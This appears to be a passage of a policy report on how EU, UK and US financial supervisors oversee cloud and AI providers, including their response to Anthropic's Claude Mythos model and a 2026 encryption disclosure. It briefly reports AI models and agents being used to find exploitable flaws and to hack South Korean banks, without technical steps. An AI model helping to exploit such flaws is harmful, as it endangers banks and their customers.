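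The daily penalty is at most 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. A provider with a yearly turnover of €100 billion takes in about €274 million a day, so it would pay up to €2.74 million a day. The penalty can run for no more than six months, so the provider would pay at most about €500 million in total.

The maximum penalty is about half a percent of a company's annual turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would pay no more than about €50 million. The overseer must give the provider at least 30 days to comply before imposing a penalty, and the payments stop once the provider complies. The penalties can make a company hand over documents, but they are too small to deter one that has a strong reason to keep something secret. By July 2026 the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any of the 19 providers, according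 to PwC Legal.

### Why a recommendation is not an order

DORA's daily penalty applies to the first four powers in the table but not to recommendations. A provider can therefore be penalised for failing to say what it did about a recommendation, but not for truthfully saying that it did nothing. The lead overseer cannot order a provider to change its systems, and there is no licence for it to withdraw. The supervisors of the financial firms hold the binding powers, which apply to those firms.

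Pressure on the provider therefore has to travel through its customers:

1. The lead overseer adopts its recommendations within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection. Before that, the provider gets 30 days to show how they would affect customers outside finance.
2. The provider has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendations or to explain why it won't. If it doesn't reply, or the explanation is inadequate, the overseer normally names it in public.
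3. Supervisors tell the financial firms about the risks, and the firms must take them into account. A supervisor that thinks a firm is doing too little warns it that a decision may follow within 60 days.
4. As a last resort, the supervisor can require the firm to suspend its use of the service, in part or completely, until the provider has dealt with the risks. If necessary, it can make the firm end the contract.

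If everyone takes all the time allowed, the process takes seven months or more, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that the inspectors examined.

Suspension, the last resort, is also hard to use against the providers that financial firms depend on most. The authorities designate a provider partly because its customers would struggle to replace it, and a supervisor that told banks to stop using Microsoft's cloud could cause the disruption it was trying to prevent. Suspension is a more believable threat against an AI tool that drafts letters or summarises files, since staff can do that work by hand for a while, but it will become less so as firms come to depend on such tools.

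Most providers will probably still follow most recommendations, because banks are valuable customers and few suppliers want an EU authority to name them as a risk. A test may come soon. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for the authorities to act on slow or poor patching by large technology companies. DORA lists the roll-out of patches among the subjects on which the overseers can issue recommendations.

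### What the registers reveal about AI

The registers work best for direct purchases. If a bank pays OpenAI for access to a model, the contract belongs in the bank's register, and the authorities can count how many banks have such contracts. Models built into another company's product are much harder for them to find.

Suppose an insurer buys a claims-handling tool from a software company, which built it on a model that Microsoft hosts. The insurer lists the software company in its register. The EU's standard form for registers has a section for subcontractors, but firms only have to fill it in for services that support critical or important functions. The form has no category for AI models. If the insurer doesn't consider the tool critical, it doesn't have to list anyone else. If it considers the tool critical, it has to ask the software company who else is involved, and the software company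 may name only Microsoft if the model's developer counts as having supplied only a component.

A firm that uses an open-weight model may have no contract with its developer to record. A software company can also add an AI feature, without a new contract, to a product that an insurer has used for years. So the registers do not reliably show embedded models, and the authorities will tend to underestimate how much of finance depends on each developer. These gaps also affect designation, because the first-step thresholds depend on the same data.

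The law covers more than the data does. The criteria count both direct reliance on a provider and reliance through subcontractors, and the Commission says the authorities should assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. The authorities may also use information other than the registers.

Cloud companies are the obvious source of information on which AI models financial firms use. They know which models their customers call, since they bill for it, and the lead overseer can demand any information it needs for its work. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on reporting also requires designated providers to supply details of their subcontracting. The authorities would probably learn more by asking Amazon, Google and Microsoft about their financial customers' use of each model than they do from thousands of registers. They would still miss models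 that software companies buy directly from developers, and the cloud companies might not know that a particular software company serves insurers.

Financial firms may not fully know how much they depend on AI and cloud suppliers either. In November 2026 the ECB recommended that they map this dependence and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports.

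### If an AI developer joined the list

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for direct oversight in future. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in coming under it, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also describes this oversight as an eventual possibility. It may appeal to developers because one that sells to hundreds of banks must answer similar questions from all of them, and pointing to an official overseer may help it win their business.

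Until then, the authorities have to approach developers indirectly. The European Supervisory Authorities' joint *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (July 2026) calls DORA and the EU's AI Act, which has its own rules for developers, "a solid foundation" for dealing with the models' cyber risks. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) points out that the statement places no new legal duties on developers and will instead affect them through the demands of their financial customers.

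The authorities also began asking some of the designated providers how they assess and reduce the risks from frontier models. They will use the answers to plan future oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent detect and manage AI*. Pinsent Masons notes that days before the statement, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that models they were developing had been behind cybersecurity incidents. The overseers could ask Microsoft or Amazon how they protected themselves against such models, but had no power under DORA to demand an explanation from OpenAI or Anthropic.

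If the EU authorities designated a model developer as a critical provider, a lead overseer could read its incident reports, question its managers about how it tests new versions, and recommend that it give banks longer notice before withdrawing an old one. The overseer could also coordinate with British regulators, who signed a memorandum on critical providers with the EU authorities in January 2026. None of the American powers over suppliers applies as directly to the company that trains the model.

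Designation would do less to address the content of a model's outputs. DORA deals with technology risk, so the overseer mainly assesses whether a service is secure and keeps running, including its recovery plans and incident handling. The assessment also covers the "quality" of services, which an ambitious overseer might extend to a model's accuracy. But a model that is secure and always available could pass even if it consistently understated the debts of self-employed loan applicants. The banks that use it and their supervisors would still have to deal with those errors.

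## How Britain brought four cloud providers under financial supervision

British financial regulators can write binding rules for a critical third party and order it to change how it works, which the EU's overseers cannot do. They had to wait a long time to use these powers, because only the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, can decide which suppliers are critical.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system, had been watching firms' dependence on shared suppliers since 2017. In a survey that the Bank published in 2020, two companies supplied about seven in ten of the banks and eight in ten of the insurers that rented cloud infrastructure, according to Claims Journal's *Tech Giants Face More BOE Scrutiny Under Supplier Risk Rules*. A year later the committee concluded that this reliance could increase the risk to financial stability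 unless regulators could oversee the suppliers more directly.

Parliament created the powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Under the test in HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party only if it thinks a failure or disruption of the company's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. Unlike the EU's rules, the Act sets no numerical thresholds.

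The Bank of England, the FCA, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, share the work. The Bank's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) sets out what they consider: first how many firms use a supplier and how important those firms are, then what the services support, and then anything else that could spread a failure. They normally recommend a candidate to the Treasury, which expects the process to take about six months, half of it for the company to respond. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.

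The regulators published their final rules in November 2024, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They apply only to designated companies, and no company was designated for the next eighteen months.

### The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages

Two large outages happened before the Treasury had designated any provider. CrowdStrike sells security software that firms install on their own Windows computers, where it runs deep inside the operating system to spot attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a small file of new detection settings. The file made the software look for a 21st value where only 20 existed, so the software read memory it should not have touched and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Staff often had to repair them by hand, one at a time, and the number of machines online did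 not return to about 99% of normal until 29 July.

In finance, the London Stock Exchange's service for company announcements stopped publishing for part of the day, although trading continued. Staff at the insurer Allianz had trouble logging in to their computers.

Since 2022, British supervisors had required banks to set a limit on disruption to each important service, and banks had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within it. An examiner could reasonably ask why a bank let an outside company update all its machines at once. But the supervisors could not demand anything from CrowdStrike itself, such as a report on the cause or a test of how it released updates. The Act was in place, but the regulators had not finished their rules under it.

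They would be in much the same position if it happened again, since CrowdStrike is not among the four companies the Treasury designated in July 2026 or on the EU's list of nineteen. Microsoft is on both lists, but that doesn't help much, because banks buy CrowdStrike's software separately. Updates to hosted AI models can spread as quickly as that file did, but they are harder to notice than a computer that won't start.

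The second outage began at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025, British time. Amazon used automated programs to update the internet addresses of one of its main databases in northern Virginia. One program fell behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, and another program then deleted the old set because it was out of date. This left the database without an address, so other services could not find it, and many that depended on it failed. Amazon restored the address within about three hours, but took about fifteen to get everything back to normal.

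The outage restricted access to Lloyds Banking Group's online services, the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the British tax authority's website, Financial Institutions News reported. Halifax, which belongs to Lloyds, also had problems, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. A fault in Virginia could affect British customers partly because some of Amazon's worldwide functions, such as changes to access permissions, ran through that region. A bank that kept all its data in London might not have known it depended on Virginia.

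By then the rules for critical third parties had been in force for almost ten months, but they did not yet apply to Amazon. Although supervisors could question Lloyds about its backup arrangements, they could not require Amazon to report to them during the outage or answer questions afterwards. Amazon published a detailed explanation within days, but it chose what to include.

Designation would probably not have prevented the outage, and the regulators assume that some incidents are inevitable. But it would have given them a right to information, largely regardless of where the fault occurred. The rules cover a critical service to British firms wherever the provider carries it out, and the regulators can ask other companies in the provider's group for information, including an American parent. The tax authority would not have benefited directly, because the regime covers only services to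 financial firms.

### What the four companies must do

The Treasury announced its first designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect three days later. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names four legal entities: Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Britain requires a foreign company to provide a UK address for documents and a contact person but, unlike the EU, does not require it to set up a local subsidiary.

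Most of the duties apply to "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The regulators jointly set out what they expect in the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024).

| Duty | What it involves | When |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider explains how it meets the rules and where it falls short | Within three months of designation, so by mid-October 2026, then every year |
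| Scenario tests | The provider assumes a severe but plausible failure and works out whether it could keep disruption to each systemic service within a tolerable limit | First tests by July 2027, then at least yearly |
| Joint exercises | The provider rehearses its response to an incident with a sample of its financial customers | First exercise by July 2027, then at least every two years |
| Incident reports | The provider reports in stages on serious disruption, or on serious threats to firms' data | When an incident happens |
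| Skilled-person reviews | An outside expert examines the provider and reports to the regulators | When the regulators ask |

The provider does much of this work itself. It writes its own assessment, which the regulators warned should not reflect an excessive "good news culture". It also chooses its own test scenarios, though it should show them to the regulators in advance, and the regulators can ask for others. Its regular tests should include a disruption during a major update, which is roughly what happened to CrowdStrike's customers.

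Skilled-person reviews partly make up for the regulators' lack of specialists. The Bank and the FCA already use them at banks. For a critical third party, they could hire someone who understands how a cloud company automates its address records, or how a developer tests a model. The regulators would still need to know enough to ask the right question and judge the answer.

If a provider breaks the rules, the regulators can censure it publicly, put conditions on its services, or ban it from serving financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), which does not list fines among the sanctions. As in the EU, a complete ban on a large cloud provider would be hard to use. The power to give orders matters more because it lets the regulators tell a provider to fix a specific problem without first threatening to cut off its customers.

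The four cloud providers are "under oversight, not supervision", as the lawyer Angus McFadyen put it in Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The regulators do not license them as they do banks. They ask for evidence that a provider is financially sound but set no capital requirement. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) distinguishes designation from authorisation and describes the oversight as limited to the resilience of services. Banks remain fully responsible for the suppliers they choose.

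### When the service stays up but the answers are wrong

Oversight of resilience could cover a model that never goes offline but often gives bad answers, because the detailed guidance defines "disruption" to include a drop in the quality of a service, and a service "not performing as intended", even in part. The regulators give an example in which many firms rely on the same AI model from a critical third party and the model begins to drift, which means that its results get worse as the world changes. Those firms could then all make the same bad trades.

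Suppose a developer has been designated, and enough banks use its model in lending for the service to count as systemic. If a new version starts misreading loan files, the regulators could reasonably call that a disruption. They could demand an incident report and could probably order the developer to restore the old version for banks.

A model that has always understated the debts of self-employed applicants is a harder case, because it has not got worse. The developer could argue that the model is performing as intended, since the developer never promised accuracy on that task. The regulators could reply that nobody intends a model to get debts wrong. They would also have to show that the errors threaten the financial system, and a few thousand unfair refusals would hardly do that. The FCA would more likely deal with those refusals through the banks, since its Consumer Duty requires them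 to aim for good outcomes for retail customers.

Cloud contracts make this harder, because the regulators do not expect a provider to take on duties that the contract clearly leaves to its customers. An AI developer would say that checking a model's answers is the bank's job. The regulators could partly answer by citing their guidance, where they note that these contracts divide responsibility between two parties and ignore what happens when a service fails for many customers at once.

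Outages are also easier to test for than wrong answers. A provider can measure how long a service is down and set a limit in hours. To set a limit on wrong answers, it would need an agreed way to count them, and a developer often can't tell whether an answer about a particular borrower was right. Regulators who wanted the regime to cover the quality of answers would have to work out a measure with the banks, which eventually learn who repays.

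It is less clear how far the full rules apply to the AI the four companies already sell. All four offer AI models through their clouds, but the Treasury tells each company by letter which services it considers material. If Amazon's model-hosting service counts as systemic and Anthropic's models are essential to it, Amazon must take reasonable steps to make sure Anthropic cooperates and gives the regulators the information they need. That goes further than anything the US regulators can clearly demand, although the British regulators could not give Anthropic orders themselves.

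A designated company has to be open with the regulators even about services that are not systemic. The regulators could therefore ask Google which of its models British banks use, even if the Treasury's letter to Google does not mention AI. This may be the most useful thing the designations have done for AI oversight so far, since the regulators otherwise depend heavily on a survey of firms every two years. From 18 March 2027 many firms will also have to submit annual registers of their important suppliers, but a bank will be able to leave out an AI tool it regards as unimportant.

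### What the MPs asked for

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, began an inquiry into AI in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, and letters from six large AI and cloud companies. The committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

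The committee made three main requests. It asked the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026, and it asked the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said she was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

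The committee published the replies on 16 April, and all three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label. *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury disputed that the overall framework was ineffective and pointed out that existing rules already require firms to manage the risks of AI. Lucy Rigby, then the minister responsible, said the Treasury was gathering evidence on several possible designations and expected to decide on the first that year. Hillier was unimpressed and complained in Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* of "apparent inertia" at the Treasury and of powers "sitting unused".

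The Treasury's defence has some merit. A designation applies to a particular legal entity, and a company like Amazon has many. HSF Kramer (2026) quotes a letter in which the Treasury told the committee that its assessments had included finding the most relevant entity in each group. The regulators also had no equivalent of the contract registers that EU authorities use. But they had known since 2020 how few cloud providers the sector relied on, and by the time MPs questioned Treasury officials in November 2025, several providers had said they expected to be designated. An official said at that hearing that a decision would take about six months once the regulators had sent their list. The first decisions came eighteen months after the rules took effect, so either the regulators sent their list late or the Treasury took much longer than planned. The EU's law began to apply in the same month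 as the British rules, and the EU named its first providers about ten months later.

The Bank replied at greater length, in a letter from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) lists years of work, including 2023 principles on model risk for banks, a consortium with industry and several rounds of meetings with firms. The Bank also works with the government's AI Security Institute on the risks that AI agents pose to financial stability. Most of this is monitoring and discussion, which is more than waiting but doesn't oblige firms to do much. It also seems inconsistent with what the regulators told the committee during its inquiry, when they described their approach as reactive, dealing with the effects of AI when they occur (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

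Breeden agreed with the aim of stress testing for AI but did not promise a separate test. In an ordinary stress test, the Bank checks whether lenders' capital would survive an imagined recession. For AI, the Bank is instead examining a range of economic and market outcomes that AI might cause, and will use them to shape its broader stress tests. It is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and studying with other countries' authorities whether AI agents might all trade in the same direction.

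There is a good case for this, because nobody knows yet what a standard AI shock would look like, and a badly chosen one could falsely reassure people. But the MPs wanted the tests to prepare firms, and the Bank's internal analysis does not show an individual bank what it would do if its main model became unreliable. The cyber and operational tests come closer to doing so.

The FCA argued that AI changes too quickly for its traditional method of writing rules and guidance. It agreed to share examples of good practice, which is less than the MPs had requested. Examples help well-intentioned firms, but may still leave a senior manager unsure how much checking is enough. The FCA also pointed to its testing programmes and to the Mills Review, which it had commissioned on the future of AI in retail finance. The review has since recommended closer coordination between the rules on firms' resilience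 and the regime for critical third parties.

The July designations met the cloud half of the MPs' first request, more than five months before their deadline. The Treasury chose the four companies because they were the largest cloud providers to British finance. It did not designate OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. Hillier welcomed the decision and said only that "there may come a time" to consider designating specific AI firms, a milder position than her committee had taken in January.

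Breeden confirmed that the law allows the Treasury to designate a supplier of AI services if a failure of those services would threaten financial stability. She also wrote that firms' use of generative or agentic AI did not yet seem to create such a risk, but that the risk could grow rapidly. If it does, the British process may be too slow. The Treasury allows about six months to decide on a recommendation, and a newly designated company has up to a year to carry out its first scenario tests. A developer that the regulators recommended in January 2027 might not complete its first tests until the middle of 2028, by which time banks would probably be using a different model.

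## How bank supervisors responded to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic held no banking licence, and no financial authority had designated it a critical third party. Supervisors therefore learned about Mythos mostly from what Anthropic and the US government chose to tell them.

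*Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, summarises Anthropic's account of the model. When a user asked it to, Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers' models were likely to acquire it too. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, and fewer than 1% of them had a fix. Anthropic's examples did not involve any bank's own systems, but banks use the same operating systems and browsers, often alongside much older software.

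Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The organisations included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and JPMorgan Chase was the only bank.

### Who heard first

Some US officials knew about Mythos before the announcement. CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been talking to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect critical infrastructure, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. RTÉ reported that the company also briefed senior officials and "key industry stakeholders".

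On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. JPMorgan's chief executive was invited but could not attend. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the meeting was arranged at short notice, when many of the executives were already in Washington for other business. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important.

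Smaller banks had to learn about the meeting from their lawyers or from the news, which reported it later that week. Even Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, cited press reports when it told clients the meeting's purpose on 15 April. A small bank could not have done much with Mythos, because its core provider writes and repairs most of its software. It needed to know whether that provider was using the model to check its code, but Anthropic had named only some of the organisations that had access.

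Hospitals and power companies run much of the same software, but Bessent and Powell invited only bankers. Any warning to other industries had to come from CISA or those industries' own regulators.

Supervisors abroad began with more limited steps. The Bank of Canada met its large banks on 10 April. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank of England put Mythos on the agenda of its Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which authorities and financial firms plan for disruption. *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (Reuters, 2026) reported that ECB supervisors were gathering information and planned to warn banks through their regular contacts, without calling in top managers.

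Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, said the following week that regulators would have to assess the threat quickly. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that Mythos dominated the talks among finance ministers and central bankers in Washington. Yet the FSB reportedly took until about mid-May to reach an agreement for Anthropic to explain the dangers to Bailey, according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026).

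### Who could test the model

In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos. According to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's researchers had found it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". It was the first model to complete the institute's cyber range, a simulated network on which researchers measure how far an attacker could get. The institute does not supervise banks, but it already worked with the Bank of England, so British financial supervisors could ask colleagues in government who had used the model and did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims about what it could do.

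The Federal Reserve was in a weaker position. It helped warn the largest banks in April but had no access to Mythos for at least three months. Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate on 15 July, "We are not the deciders as to who has access." He said he had been asking for access to a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed got access to Mythos after that.

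The Fed needed the model for its own defence as well as supervision, because it runs systems through which banks pay each other. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that threats to those systems were among the things that first worried Bessent about AI. Other US agencies were also waiting, and Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology officials had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use the model.

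Some of the banks that the Fed supervises got access to Mythos before the Fed. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon had access by their next earnings calls, S&P Global reported, while eurozone banks still had none on 8 May. The Dutch bank ING said it was working with suppliers inside Project Glasswing to strengthen its defences. That was probably the best a bank without access could do, but ING had to rely on what those suppliers chose to share.

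The British government had tested the model, but the large domestic banks had not been able to. Reuters reported that Bailey said on 29 May that Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis and that the delay seemed to lie in "the process with the U.S. administration". In June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic had to switch off Mythos 5, an updated version, and Fable 5, a version for wider release. Koopman (2026) reported in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI 'kill switch'* that White House officials indicated there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain.

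The US government later lifted the controls, and by mid-July Anthropic had begun to supply Mythos 5 abroad. Seers says in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the large British banks still had no date for access. The few banks in Britain with access were mainly the local operations of US lenders. Whether a bank could check its systems with Mythos thus depended more on its nationality than on how much its failure would harm British customers.

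More legal power over Anthropic would not have secured banks access to Mythos. In July, Rohit Dhawan, a Lloyds executive who advises the British government on AI in finance, suggested that Britain could bring AI companies under its financial regulators by designating them as critical providers. Designation would have let the regulators demand information about the services Anthropic sold to British firms, but it would not have entitled banks to use an unreleased model or overridden American export controls. EU law has the same gap. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* points out that DORA obliges banks to manage their technology risks but gives nobody a right to the tools they might need. European officials could therefore only negotiate. Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's head of bank supervision, told Becker that the European Commission and national governments should make an official request to Anthropic,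 "or rather the United States".

### What supervisors asked of banks

On 22 April the Bank of England's resilience group declared British finance "prepared" for the new models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). That was a bold conclusion two weeks after the announcement. Firms could judge their plans for handling an attack, but few had been able to check how many flaws Mythos would find in their own systems. The authorities seem to have been less sure. IT Brief UK reported that the Bank had begun simulating how such models could affect financial stability. According to Raconteur, the government was also considering standard tests for the AI models that British banks use, after the Bank warned that voluntary monitoring was not frequent or systematic enough.

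The main public response in Britain came on 15 May, when the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience. They said that current models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which had neglected basic security would become steadily more exposed. They wanted firms to take action in five areas:

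| Area | What firms should do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Make sure directors understand the risk well enough to set strategy, take account of systems that suppliers no longer support when deciding what to spend, and consider insurance |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Rank and repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate |
| Suppliers | Know which outside software and services are in their networks, including open-source software, and be ready to fix many flaws that others discover |
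| Protection | Control access to systems and data, and consider automated defences that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks |
| Recovery | Respond to disruption and restore services quickly, drawing on examples of good practice that the regulators published in October 2025 |

The three authorities said in a note that they did not intend to set new expectations. The advice is sound, and because they published it, a small building society could read the same text as Barclays. But it contains no deadlines or measures. A supervisor who thinks a firm takes too long to fix serious flaws must still rely on the existing operational resilience rules and argue about what is reasonable. The authorities also asked nothing of AI developers.

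The ECB became firmer over the same period. It called in eurozone banks in the last week of May, and Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, told them that not having Mythos was no excuse for slow patching. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* describes that message as close to a formal expectation. Elderson was right that banks don't need the model for most of this work, since they already had long lists of known flaws to fix. Supervisors can see from a bank's records how long each fix takes.

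A supervisor without access to the model is at a greater disadvantage when it has to judge how urgent the problem is. If a bank plans to replace an old payment system in 2029, its supervisor needs to estimate how soon an attacker with a similar model could break into it. British supervisors could ask the AI Security Institute. The ECB and, at least until July, the Fed had to rely on what Anthropic, the banks and other agencies told them.

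US supervisors began asking banks about AI in routine examinations in June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three of the main US regulators, including the Fed, had extended their questions by October. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Meanwhile, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

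By then, the supervisors had reason to worry about real attacks. That month, CrowdStrike said a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to hack South Korean banks. An executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues of fears that banks and markets could suffer major damage within six months.

These questions make good use of the supervisors' access to banks, because asking several banks the same thing can show which models the industry depends on. But a bank can describe only the AI it uses and the attacks it has noticed. It usually knows no more than its supervisor about what a developer's next model will be able to do. In November Warsh had Fed staff prepare for a range of AI outcomes, including attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies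 for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026). Fed staff can plan for such attacks without inside knowledge of unreleased models, but without it their estimates of when the attacks might come will be rougher.

It is also unclear what an American examiner can do about a poor answer, because the OCC and the FDIC now reserve binding findings mostly for legal violations and material financial harm. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop their new limits on criticising banks because the limits could hamper oversight of AI-enabled risks. Examiners could argue that a long list of unrepaired flaws now meets the threshold for a binding finding, since attackers can find the flaws much more easily. That argument would be easier to make if examiners could cite their own agency's tests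 of what such a model can do.

### Should the April briefing have been private?

Bessent and Powell's meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that this will cause trouble if one of the five banks later suffers a serious attack. Shareholders might sue the directors for ignoring a warning, or claim that the bank hid a risk it knew about. The court would then have to rely on the participants' memories to establish what the two officials had said. Shah also expects trouble from the Federal Trade Commission, but this is less convincing because the Commission's power over unfair practices does not extend to banks.

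The missing record also matters for ordinary supervision, because an examiner who visits one of these banks a year later has no official text to compare with what the bank did about the warning.

Shah proposes that the agencies set out in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend. They would then send participants a written summary, which they could keep confidential as they do examination findings. Each bank would have to pass it to the board's risk committee and record its response. This would add little work and require no new law. However, Shah's list of required participants covers systemically important banks, other large institutions, and major energy and health care organisations, so community banks would still have to learn about the meeting from the press.

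Others have objected that large firms gained an unfair advantage. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported that Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, said in April that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology" to avoid distorting competition. Nagel was talking about access to the model, which is the more serious advantage because a bank that has it can find its own flaws months before its rivals find theirs. An early briefing gives a smaller advantage of the same kind.

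The defence is that officials had to act quickly and could not say much in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of "a sense of urgency" and said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the release until officials had "figured everything out". Starting with the largest banks was sensible, because an attack on one of them would do the most damage to everyone else. So few of the flaws had been repaired that publishing technical details would have helped attackers. Shah adds that lawyers can obtain written records in a lawsuit, and that what supervisors write may later limit their freedom to act, a reason agencies might be less willing to give in public.

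Urgency justifies holding the meeting that day, but it doesn't explain why the agencies published nothing in the following weeks. They had good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret but less reason to withhold a general warning, since Anthropic had publicly announced the model's abilities on the day of the meeting. A two-page notice to every bank would have given thousands of small banks an official reason to press their core providers, without giving attackers any new information.

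### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A second test came eight months later, on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind current encryption. The companies made the discoveries "in recent months" and reported them to the US government, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is* (2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods and have not named the affected algorithms, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

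Encryption protects online banking and payments, so financial supervisors had at least as much reason to want early notice as they had in April. No published account shows that they got it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) mentions only four US bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the White House cyber office and the Director of National Intelligence. The companies referred only to "the U.S. government". None of the reports mentions the Treasury, the Fed, the OCC, the FDIC or any supervisor in Britain or the EU.

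This is weak evidence that nobody told them. The April meeting was private too, and became public only because people who knew about it talked to reporters. Officials may have warned the Treasury and the Fed privately this time too, especially since the companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when. Foreign supervisors are less likely to have heard early, given how long they waited for Mythos.

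Public statements between 30 November and 5 December would have confused supervisors who relied on them. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On 2 December the NSA called a different set of discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, in a statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The two companies did not confirm until 5 December that they had found the weaknesses behind the government's warnings.

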